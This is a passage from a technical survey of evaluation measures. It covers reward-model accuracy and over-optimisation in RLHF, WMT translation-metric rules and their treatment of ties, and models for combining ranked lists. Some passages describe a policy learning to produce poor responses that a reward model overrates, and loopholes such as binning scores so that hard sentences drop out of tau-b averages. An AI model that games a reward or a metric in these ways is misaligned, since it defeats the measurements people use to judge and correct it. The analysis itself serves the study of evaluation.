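where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, errors about high-scoring responses cost most.

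In a small example, a policy writes four responses equally often, and their true qualities are 4, 3, 2 and 1. One reward model swaps the scores of the best two responses, and another swaps those of the worst two. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.83.

| Penalty β | Average score from either reward model | True quality, best two swapped | True quality, worst two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
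| 1 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.44 |
| 1/2 | 3.84 | 3.10 | 3.83 |
| 1/3 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 3.95 |

The column with the best two responses swapped shows over-optimisation. As the penalty weakens, the reward model's scores keep rising, but true quality peaks and then falls towards 3. Swapping the worst two has almost no effect on true quality. Zhang and colleagues calculated that correctly ranking only the top 10 per cent of responses gives nearly the best possible win rate once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

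They tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote some rubrics from the prompt alone. For others, it compared pairs of responses and added criteria to tell them apart. These pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ("good"), the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro ("great"), or 16 leading models ("diverse"). A smaller model then checked each response against the rubrics.

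The high-reward accuracy test used pairs written by Qwen3-8B, and the low-reward test used pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting policy. The table shows the trained policy's win rates against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | High-reward accuracy, % | Low-reward accuracy, % | Win rate, general prompts, % | Win rate, health, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
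| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

Whether high-reward or low-reward accuracy better predicts the training outcome depends on how one scores the prediction. On the general prompts, Pearson's r with the win rate is 0.97 for high-reward accuracy and 0.79 for low-reward accuracy, while tau is 0.8 for both. If only the top choice matters, low-reward accuracy does better, because it is highest for the rubric that produced the best policy, while high-reward accuracy is highest for the runner-up. With five rubrics and accuracies measured on 1,000 prompts, some of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest evidence for the paper's argument is the step from a good pair to a great pair, which raised high-reward accuracy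 and the win rate while low-reward accuracy fell slightly.

The high-reward accuracies are below 50 per cent because two strong responses often meet the same criteria, and the test counts ties as errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from breaking ties. The evidence is also harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. However, on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, the trained policies' scores rose from 0.300 with the prompt-only rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse pairs.

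### Do the two accounts recommend the same measure?

The accounts agree that errors among poor responses matter little. They even agree that the error in the five-response example helps, although Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover that error, because it assumes that the reward model's scores and the true rewards have the same overall distribution. Applied to the example with β at 0.2, their formula for the trained policy gives the best response a probability of only 21 per cent under the true rewards, but over 99 per cent if the reward model scores the mediocre response at −1.

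The measures can disagree because harm-aware accuracy depends on the scores a reward model gives, while high-reward accuracy depends on how good the responses really are.

| Error by the reward model | Harm-aware accuracy | High-reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two poor responses, both scored below the policy's average | Ignored | Not tested |
| Swaps two fairly good responses, both scored above it | Counted | Not tested |
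| Swaps two excellent responses, both scored above it | Counted | Counted |
| Swaps two excellent responses, both scored below it | Ignored | Counted |

The last row shows the most serious disagreement. A reward model that scores excellent responses below the policy's average will train the policy away from them, and harm-aware accuracy can count this as correct. Shang and colleagues recognise the problem in their theory, which treats low scores as harmless only if the response is not one of the best. Harm-aware accuracy cannot make that exception because it does not measure how good the preferred response is.

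The theories also disagree about excellent responses that may be very unlikely at first. Errors about these responses are harmless in Shang and colleagues' theory but important in Zhang and colleagues'. The length of training explains much of the difference. Shang and colleagues' proof covers a fixed amount of training and applies only to responses below a certain probability, which shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Zhang and colleagues assume that training is complete. Harm-aware accuracy therefore suits short runs better, while high-reward accuracy suits runs that change the policy a lot. Wen and colleagues' results fit this, since pairs of top and middling responses best predicted PPO results, and pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-N results. Neither of the two theory papers computes the other's measure, so this has yet to be tested on the same reward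 models.

### Responses that the benchmark never contained

Both measures use responses collected before training. The high-reward test at least uses a stronger model's responses as a guess at what the policy will write later, but a policy can learn to write things that no other model writes.

A reward model can score well on a fixed test set and still train a policy badly. InternLM2-1.8B, which did well in PPO in the personalised test despite a poor benchmark score, had an accuracy of 82.8 per cent in Shang and colleagues' experiments. It was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. After training, the smaller Llama policy beat its own starting version only 0.9 per cent of the time, even though the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the policy learned to produce a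 kind of poor response that the reward model overrated and the test set did not contain.

Wen and colleagues tried to predict over-optimisation from accuracy alone. They assumed that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy then determines what share of any gain in score is real: one quarter at an accuracy of 2/3, a half at 3/4 and three quarters at 5/6. Under this assumption, choosing higher-scoring responses always improves true quality on average, but more slowly than the score rises. In some of their best-of-N experiments true quality did keep rising, but in others with similar accuracy it fell. Noise of this kind cannot cause a fall, so the reward models must also have made systematic errors that accuracy did not measure.

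Longer training makes such errors easier to see. When Zhang and colleagues extended their runs on health and finance, policies trained with the prompt-only rubrics, or with rubrics from a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics from four diverse pairs held up much longer but eventually declined too.

Adding stronger responses to a conventional reward model's training data helped less. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs from the starting policy and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On health prompts, the policy trained with the first had a win rate of 26.8 per cent, and the policy trained with the second had 22.4 per cent. Combining the two sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7 per cent, but the HealthBench score was 0.303, the same as with the starting policy's pairs alone. The reward model may have learned what Gemini's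 answers look like instead of what makes them good.

The standard remedy is to collect new human preferences during training and update the reward model, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to save the policy at intervals, have people label pairs of its current responses, and recompute the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. About 400 labelled pairs would estimate that accuracy to within five percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 80 to 65 per cent before training continues.

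## Translation metrics and the treatment of ties

Several of the benchmarks above count a tie between two responses as a failure, which suits best-of-N sampling. In machine translation, a tie is often the right answer, because two systems can translate a sentence equally well. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has compared automatic evaluators with human judgements since 2007 and has changed its scoring rules several times, partly because of ties.

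Translation researchers call their automatic evaluators "metrics", but this section uses "evaluators" because the rules for scoring them are also metrics. WMT scores evaluators at two levels. At the segment level, an evaluator scores several systems' translations of the same sentence or passage, much as a reward model scores several responses to one prompt. At the system level, its scores are averaged to rank whole systems.

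At the system level, WMT used Spearman's rho until 2013, Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020 and pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. Thompson and colleagues describe how each change fixed one problem and sometimes brought back another. Rho ignores how far apart two systems are. Pearson's r accounts for distance, but one very bad system can dominate it. Pairwise accuracy limits the effect of such outliers but ignores distance again. Ties hardly matter at the system level, because two systems almost never have exactly the same average, but they are common at the segment level.

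### Four versions of Kendall's tau

When both the humans and the evaluator can give ties, every pair of translations belongs to one of five groups:

- C: both prefer the same translation
- D: they prefer different ones
- E: only the evaluator has a tie
- H: only the humans have a tie
- B: both have a tie

WMT's segment-level rules up to 2022 combined the sizes of these groups in four ways.

| Version of tau | WMT years | Formula |
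|---|---|---|
| 2010 version | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − E) / (C + D + E) |
| 2013 version | 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) |
| 2014 version | 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + E) |
| Tau-b | 2021–2022 | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + E)) |

The 2010, 2013 and 2014 versions leave out every pair that the humans tied, so they don't penalize an evaluator for preferring one of two equally good translations. When only the evaluator gives a tie, the 2010 version counts it as an error, the 2013 version drops it, and the 2014 version counts it as halfway between right and wrong. Tau-b lowers the score for ties on either side. None of the formulas includes B, so none gives credit for a correct tie.

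### Evaluators that tie most pairs

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) argue that this omission became serious as translation systems and evaluators changed. Since 2020, WMT's main human scores have come from expert translators who mark each error as minor or major. The score depends on the number of errors, so two translations without errors always tie. In the 2022 English-German data, 53 per cent of the pairs tied, and in most of those neither translation had errors.

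Some newer evaluators also use only a few scores. GEMBA prompts a GPT model for a quality score, and language models tend to return the same few numbers. MaTESe marks errors as the experts do and adds up the errors' weights. Older trained models such as Metric-X and COMET-22 return long decimals, so their scores rarely tie. The table shows results on the English-German data for four of these evaluators and a dummy that gives every translation the same score. The ranks are out of 18.

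| Evaluator | Pairs it ties | Tau-b (rank) | 2010 version (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) |
| Dummy | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first under one official WMT rule and 15th under another, with the same scores on the same translations. Under the 2010 version of the rule, a tie can never help an evaluator, so breaking ties at random would improve its score. When Deutsch and colleagues did this for MaTESe, its score rose from −0.459 to about 0.15.

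Tau-b has a different loophole. If an evaluator gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. An evaluator with a tau-b of 0.8 on one sentence and −0.2 on another averages 0.3. If it gave every translation of the second sentence the same score, its average would be 0.8.

Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They divided Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bands and replaced each score with its band number. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to order, often landed in the same band. Many difficult sentences therefore dropped out of the average, and the average tau-b rose substantially, even though the band numbers contained less information than the original scores.

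The loophole also affects evaluators whose developers never meant to use it. MaTESe ranked above Metric-X when its tau-b came from 773 sentences and Metric-X's came from 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scores higher, at 0.296 to MaTESe's 0.281.

### Credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose a version of pairwise accuracy that treats a tie as a third possible verdict:

accuracy with tie credit = (C + B) / (C + D + E + H + B)

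It is always defined, so no sentence drops out.

On its own, this rule severely penalizes evaluators that give fine-grained scores. Metric-X almost never gives an exact tie, so it is wrong on nearly all of the 53 per cent of pairs that the humans tied. It scores 0.325 and comes 11th, while the dummy scores 0.534 and comes fourth.

Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which chooses a threshold ε for each evaluator and treats two translations as tied if their scores differ by no more than ε. It tries every score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. With calibration, Metric-X rises to 0.605 and takes first place. MaTESe, which led without calibration, stays at 0.582 and falls to fourth, and the dummy is last.

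Calibration also narrows the range of scores. Any evaluator can match the dummy's 0.534 if ε is large enough to tie every pair, so all 18 evaluators score between 0.534 and 0.605. One of them, REUSE, orders more pairs wrongly than correctly when neither it nor the humans tie them, but it still scores 0.534. A calibrated accuracy should therefore be compared with the share of pairs that the humans tied, not with zero or one half.

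### Five translations under six rules

Suppose five systems translate one sentence. Human experts find no errors in the first three translations, one minor error in the fourth and one major error in the fifth. A coarse evaluator and a fine one score them as follows.

| Translation | Human score | Coarse evaluator | Fine evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 96 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| 3 | 0 | 90 | 93 |
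| 4 | −1 | 90 | 84 |
| 5 | −5 | 50 | 88 |

The coarse evaluator misses the minor error. It orders four pairs correctly, ties three correctly and ties three wrongly, so C = 4, B = 3 and E = 3. The fine evaluator orders six pairs correctly, puts the last two translations in the wrong order and separates three pairs that should be tied, so C = 6, D = 1 and H = 3.

| Rule | Coarse | Fine | Higher score |
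|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, 2010 version | 0.14 | 0.71 | Fine |
| Tau, 2013 version | 1.00 | 0.71 | Coarse |
| Tau, 2014 version | 0.57 | 0.71 | Fine |
| Tau-b | 0.76 | 0.60 | Coarse |
| Accuracy with tie credit | 0.70 | 0.60 | Coarse |
| The same, calibrated | 0.70 | 0.90 | Fine |

With ε = 3, the fine evaluator's first three translations count as tied and the other seven pairs keep their order, so nine of the ten pairs are right. No threshold helps the coarse evaluator, because its scores differ by either 0 or 40 and a threshold of 40 would tie every pair.

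Which evaluator is better depends on its use. The fine evaluator, with a cut-off of 90, works well for finding translations that need no editing, since the coarse one passes a translation with an error. The coarse evaluator is the better choice for catching only major errors, because the fine one scores the translation with the major error above the one with the minor error.

### Calibrating on the test data

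One objection to tie calibration is that it sets the threshold using the same human scores that the evaluator has to predict. This favours fine evaluators, because a threshold can add ties but not remove them. In the example, calibration adds 0.20 or more to the fine evaluator's accuracy and nothing to the coarse one's, and the same happens with Metric-X and MaTESe.

The best threshold ε depends on how many ties the test data contain, which a user with new translations would not know. Overfitting in the usual sense is not a problem, because there is only one number to set and a very large number of pairs. When Deutsch and colleagues set ε from random samples of a tenth of the pairs, accuracy on the full set changed by less than 0.0001.

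Deutsch and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold for another evaluator, BLEURT-20, on one year's data and applying it to another year's. For English to German, accuracy changed by about 2 per cent of its value. For Chinese to English, the threshold did not carry over, probably because 23 per cent of pairs were tied in 2021 and 41 per cent in 2022. They reply that the rule is not meant to test the threshold, that setting it optimally for every evaluator makes evaluators with different scales comparable, and that other evaluations also tune some settings on test data.

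The reply is reasonable if the aim is to compare how much information the scores contain. It is weaker if the aim is to predict how often an evaluator will correctly call a tie in practice. The choice also matters because some of the differences are small. If the fine evaluators lost 2 per cent of their English-German accuracy, Metric-X would still lead with 0.593, but COMET-22 would drop from 0.594 to 0.582, level with MaTESe.

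### Soft pairwise accuracy

At the system level, exact ties are rare but near-ties are common. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts the evaluator's ranking of two systems as right or wrong even if humans could hardly tell the systems apart. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence that one system is better than the other based on human scores with the confidence based on the evaluator's scores.

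They measure confidence with a permutation test. For two systems, a program takes each segment and randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores, then computes the difference between the averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its actual lead. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, one near 1 means that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable. The score is

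soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p from humans − p from evaluator|)

In this constructed example, humans find systems F and G about equal and both clearly better than H.

| Pair | p, humans | p, evaluator X | p, evaluator Y | Agreement, X | Agreement, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| F and H | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
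| G and H | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Evaluator X puts all three pairs in the right order, so its ordinary pairwise accuracy is 1, while Y gets two of three. Soft pairwise accuracy reverses the ranking, with 0.96 for Y and 0.76 for X. The one pair Y gets wrong is two systems that the humans could barely separate, whereas X's scores only weakly indicate that H is worse.

On real data, soft pairwise accuracy mainly separated evaluators that pairwise accuracy had tied. With 14 systems there are only 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take few values. On the 2022 English-German data, it gave 21 evaluators only 11 distinct values, and five evaluators had the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each evaluator its own value and raised the number of statistically significant differences between evaluators from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. Over six datasets from 2022 and 2023, it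 produced on average 31 per cent more significant differences and 40 per cent more significance clusters, which are groups of evaluators that share a rank because the test does not separate them. The gain varied by dataset, and on the 2023 Chinese-English data both methods produced seven clusters.

A rule that separates more evaluators does not necessarily rank them better, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true order. Their other evidence is that the ranking changed less when they removed some of the translation systems. The method also assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores, which is not true of some older evaluators, including the widely used BLEU.

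### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

WMT adopted tie-calibrated accuracy for segments in 2023 and soft pairwise accuracy for systems in 2024, and it used both in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report the results of 45 evaluators on 14 language pairs with reference translations. These are some of them:

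| Evaluator | Method | Systems | Segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.593 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.351 |

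The leading metric differed by level, with GPT-4.1 first on systems, YiSi-1 on segments and TASER-Ref on the average. When Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level results with ordinary instead of soft pairwise accuracy, GPT-4.1 again scored 0.849 and ranked first. However, the number of significance clusters fell from 20 to 10, and Claude 4 joined GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref in the top cluster.

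For some evaluators, the choice of translation systems had a larger effect than the change of rule. COMET-22's score changed by 0.008 when the rule changed, but rose by 0.060 when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers might have tuned against automatic evaluators.

The tie rule may explain part of the gap between the language models' system and segment results. Sentinel-src, which the organisers include to expose flaws in the test, cannot distinguish between translations of the same passage, so it ties them all. Its segment accuracy of 0.193 should therefore be about the share of pairs that the humans tied. Random scores with many decimals would order half of the remaining pairs correctly, giving an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 ranks whole systems very well but scores below 0.40 on segments, most likely because it gave many unequal translations the same round score, and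 calibration cannot break those ties. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well older evaluators such as YiSi-1 did on segments. They suggest that longer and harder passages and a wider range of languages may have contributed, and call for further analysis.

In 2026 WMT changed the segment-level rule again. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models, the official measures were "Pairwise Difference Pearson" for segments, soft pairwise accuracy for systems, and the average of the two. WMT also changed the human scoring. Annotators saw three translations side by side and scored each from 0 to 100, according to the instructions to participants (WMT, 2026).

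The new segment measure correlates differences in human scores between pairs of translations with the corresponding differences in evaluator scores. It needs no separate rule for ties because a tie is a difference of zero. If each pair counts in both directions, the measure for a single sentence equals Pearson's r. In the five-translation example, that gives 0.98 for the coarse evaluator and 0.53 for the fine one, so the evaluators' order changes again. The coarse evaluator scores well because it finds the one large difference in quality. The new measure could therefore help language models that use few distinct scores, but it could also bring back the sensitivity to outliers that led WMT to drop Pearson's r at the system level.

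WMT also made detecting error-free segments a separate task in 2026. Much of the credit for ties had come from detecting such segments, since most tied pairs in the older data were two perfect translations.

Other evaluations in 2026 use different combinations. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, uses tau-b for segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. *TQLite* (2026), which trains small, fast evaluators, uses tie-calibrated accuracy for segments and ordinary pairwise accuracy for systems.

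A paper subtitle in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the main finding of the 2026 evaluation: "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The rule and the human scoring both changed that year, so comparing the 2026 ranking with the 2025 one cannot show how much of that result comes from better evaluators. Rescoring the 2026 entries with tie-calibrated accuracy would show whether the leader depends on the new rule.

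## Ranked lists fitted with different probability models

WMT's rules compare an evaluator with a set of human scores, but sometimes an analyst also has to choose a rule for combining the human judgments. If a hundred people each rank the same few responses or systems, the analyst has to turn their lists into one reference ranking. The standard methods can disagree about which item comes first, even when everyone has ranked every item.

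### Four ways to combine rankings

Suppose each rater puts three items, A, B and C, in order of preference. The simplest method keeps the first choices and discards the rest. If a, b and c are positive strengths, the model is

P(A is first) = a / (a + b + c)

and the fitted strengths are the items' shares of first choices.

Rank breaking splits each list into pairs. The list A, B, C becomes "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C". The analyst then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which public leaderboards also fit to their users' votes. The model sets P(A beats B) = a / (a + b), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Fitting the pairs this way treats the three results as independent, although they come from one person and can never form a cycle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

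In the Plackett-Luce model, the rater picks a favourite from all three items, then a favourite from the remaining two:

P(A, B, C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

Rank-ordered logit uses the same formula but lets the strengths depend on other variables. Both models assume Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Fang and colleagues mention a well-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. If commuters split evenly between a car and a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should draw passengers mainly from the red one. Under the axiom, it draws equally from the car and the red bus.

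The Mallows model has no strengths. It has a central order and a number φ between 0 and 1, and an order becomes less likely the further it is from the centre. In *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which uses the model to train language models, the formula is

P(order) = φ^distance / (sum of φ^distance over all possible orders)

The usual distance between two orders is the number of pairs they rank differently, which is also the count used to compute Kendall's tau. The best-fitting centre is then the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters' lists. This assumes that raters share one order and depart from it at random, and that a reversal at the top is as likely as one at the bottom. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) argues that this is wrong for tasks where the position of an error matters, and estimates both the distance and the centre from the data.

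### One hundred raters and three orders

In this constructed example, 45 raters rank three items A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. The results below are new calculations, not figures from a published study.

A has the most first choices, with 45 to B's 30 and C's 25. The broken pairs give a different picture:

| Pair | Prefer the first item | Prefer the second item |
|---|---|---|
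| A and B | 45 | 55 |
| A and C | 45 | 55 |
| B and C | 75 | 25 |

B wins 55 + 75 = 130 pairs, A wins 90 and C wins 80. The fitted Bradley-Terry strengths are 0.481 for B, 0.277 for A and 0.242 for C, which make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. For example, A's expected wins are 100 × (0.277/0.758 + 0.277/0.519) = 90.

For Plackett-Luce, let the strengths add up to 1. The probability of all 100 lists is then

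[ab/(b + c)]^45 × [bc/(a + c)]^30 × [bc/(a + b)]^25

which is largest at a = 0.230, b = 0.522 and c = 0.249. Again, expected and actual wins match, but here a win means being chosen from whatever remains. A was available in 155 choices, namely all 100 first choices and the 55 second choices by raters who had not yet picked it, and it won 45. C won 55 of 175, a slightly higher share.

The Mallows centre is the order B, C, A, which disagrees with the raters on the fewest pairs, 25 + 45 + 45 = 115. The order B, A, C disagrees on 125 pairs, the order A, B, C on 135, and the other three orders on at least 165. The best-fitting value of φ is about 0.68, so each additional reversed pair makes an order about a third less likely.

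| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A, B, C |
| Bradley-Terry on broken pairs | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 | B, A, C |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.25 | B, C, A |
| Mallows | – | – | – | B, C, A |

A is ranked first most often, but it also comes last on 55 of the 100 lists. Counting first choices ignores those last places. Breaking the lists into pairs gives A two wins for every first place, which is enough to keep it above C. Plackett-Luce counts a first place as one choice, so A falls to the bottom.

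The Mallows result depends on the distance. If the distance is the sum of squared differences in place, as in Spearman's rho, the best centre ranks the items by their average place. The averages are 1.7 for B, 2.1 for A and 2.2 for C, so the centre becomes B, A, C.

Which order to use depends on the decision. If everyone must get the same item, B is the best choice, because a majority prefers it to each of the others and nobody ranks it last. A company that can offer two items and let users choose should offer A and B, which gives 75 raters their favourite and the other 25 their second choice. Offering B and C, the top two under Plackett-Luce and Mallows, would give only 55 their favourite.

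The counts are best read as percentages of a large group. If there were only 100 raters, resampling them would turn the 55–45 majority against A into a majority for A about one time in seven. Real rankings can be much more stable. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fitted a Mallows model to an LLM judge's rankings of five language models by trying all 120 possible centres. The same centre fit best in all 1,000 resamples.

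### Signs of a divided group

If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, the first three methods should agree. Han and Xu (2023) proved in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* that fitting full rankings, first choices or broken pairs gives the same strengths once there is enough data. The methods then differ only in precision and computing time. If they clearly disagree on a large sample, the model probably does not describe the raters.

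Luce's axiom fails badly in the example. A leads B by 45 to 30 in first choices, so under the axiom A should get 60 per cent of the votes if C were withdrawn. But all 25 raters who put C first prefer B to A, so A would get only 45 per cent. The fitted Plackett-Luce model gives the order A, B, C a probability of 16 per cent, although 45 per cent of the raters chose it, and gives 25 per cent to B, A, C, which nobody chose. The Mallows model fits no better, giving A, B, C a probability of 13 per cent.

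Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, explains this kind of failure by showing that Plackett-Luce has the same form as a standard model of survival times. Suppose each rater gives each item a mark. The model can describe two items if one tends to get higher marks across the whole scale, but not if one gets more of both the best and the worst marks, as A would. Nagpal warns that the model will probably misestimate preferences on polarising subjects for this reason, but reports no experiment measuring the size of the errors.

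One remedy is a mixture model, which assumes two or more groups of raters, each with its own item strengths, but it needs more than three items. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that, when every rater ranks all n items, the rankings cannot determine a Plackett-Luce mixture if the number of groups is at least (n + 1)/2. With three items, that rules out even two groups, because different pairs of groups can produce exactly the same rankings. An analyst with these 100 lists would do better to report that the raters are split over A.

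Incomplete lists cause a separate problem. If an analyst uses every pair that a partial order ranks and weights them all equally, the resulting error can remain no matter how many lists there are, according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016). The remedy is to use only certain pairs, chosen according to the order's form.

### PRISM-X: three methods, one order

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, analysed the same human rankings by first choice, rank-ordered logit and Plackett-Luce. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had given feedback for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four language models side by side, without knowing which was which:

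- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the base model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences ("pooled")
- the base model fine-tuned in the same way, but with settings learned for each user ("personal")
- a Llama model given a description of the user in its prompt ("prompted")

Each person did this four times, on different subjects. After at least two minutes of conversation, they ranked the four models, then rated each from 0 to 100.

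| Model | First choice, odds relative to base | Rank-ordered logit, odds relative to base | Plackett-Luce strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| Pooled | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

All three methods give the same order. Kirk and colleagues describe the conclusions as substantively identical, which fits the order better than the size of the effect. The first choices imply that the personal model would beat the base model in 63 per cent of direct comparisons (1.70/2.70), while the full rankings imply 58 per cent.

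Under Luce's axiom, these two figures should match. The gap remains when trials with technical errors are left out, so those errors do not explain it. The fine-tuned models may appeal strongly to some people and less to others, or people may rank the lower places less carefully. The published averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of method could affect only one decision, whether to learn settings for each user or train on pooled preferences. Using full rankings instead of first choices reduces the standard error of the difference between the two fine-tuned models from 0.057 to 0.041, about as much as doubling the number of rankings would. The p-value falls from 0.31 to 0.075. With the 0–100 ratings it is 0.035 after correction for multiple tests, so only the ratings pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. But the personal model has a small advantage under every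 method. It has a 51 per cent chance of beating the pooled model under Plackett-Luce, and it is 1.5 points ahead in the ratings. These estimates would be more useful than the threshold to a company deciding whether to store settings for millions of users.

Response length affected the conclusions more than the choice of ranking model. People preferred longer responses, and the fine-tuned models' responses were longer. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the base model, but the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably. The prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant.

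People were not fully consistent either. When Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking, its top model matched the top model in the ranking that person had just given only 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, asked to play each participant and rank the same conversations, picked the person's favourite 40 per cent of the time. The Plackett-Luce strengths fitted to its rankings still had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones, although the top two models were swapped. A simulation like this could identify the weakest model, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether to learn settings for each user.

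### Fourteen recommendation algorithms

In a study of recommender systems, which suggest products or films, the ranking methods also agreed on the leaders but disagreed lower down. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, tested 14 algorithms on 89 datasets. They treated each dataset as a rater, ranking the algorithms on it by NDCG over their top ten suggestions. They then combined the rankings with Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, and also simply averaged the NDCG scores.

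The table compares each result with the Bradley-Terry order. The last two rows cover datasets in which the order of users' actions is a weak predictor of what they will do next. The counts and tau come from the published rankings.

| Datasets and method | Pairs reversed, of 91 | Tau | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, Plackett-Luce | 4 | 0.91 | Seq-KNN, as in Bradley-Terry |
| All, average score | 9 | 0.80 | EASEr instead of Seq-KNN |
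| Non-sequential, Plackett-Luce | 6 | 0.87 | LightGCN, as in Bradley-Terry |
| Non-sequential, average score | 9 | 0.80 | EASEr instead of LightGCN |

Over all datasets, the same five algorithms lead under both probability models, and only third and fourth place are swapped. On the non-sequential datasets, UltraGCN moves from fifth to second under Plackett-Luce. A developer with time to test two algorithms would therefore try LightGCN and UltraGCN under Plackett-Luce, but LightGCN and ALS under the other model. Item-KNN makes the largest move, rising from ninth to fifth on the 20 datasets with the longest user histories. Grishina and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty in these data, so it would be unwise to drop an algorithm because of its rank under one model.

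The choice between wins and average scores matters more, because it changes which algorithm ranks first. An average gives more weight to datasets where the scores differ widely. In a test on datasets left out of the fitting, ten at a time, the algorithm that Bradley-Terry ranked first was the best 24 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the algorithm with the best average score.

Grishina and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry is more accurate because it takes the strength of opponents into account. That matters when some comparisons are missing. When every algorithm meets every other equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the same order as counting wins.

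They also report that Bradley-Terry's order has the highest average tau with the rankings on individual datasets, at 0.567 against 0.558 for Plackett-Luce. This test favours methods that count pairs. The Mallows centre has the highest average tau by definition, but they did not fit a Mallows model. In the example with 100 raters, the average tau is 0.23 for B, C, A; 0.17 for B, A, C; and 0.10 for A, B, C. A test of how often an order's first item matches a rater's first choice would instead favour A, B, C.

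### A training loss is also a choice of metric

A developer can train a policy directly on ranked lists, without first combining them into one order. The training loss then determines which errors matter. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared several losses for lists of responses. It built on DPO, where a response's score s measures how much more likely the policy is to write it than it was at the start of training.

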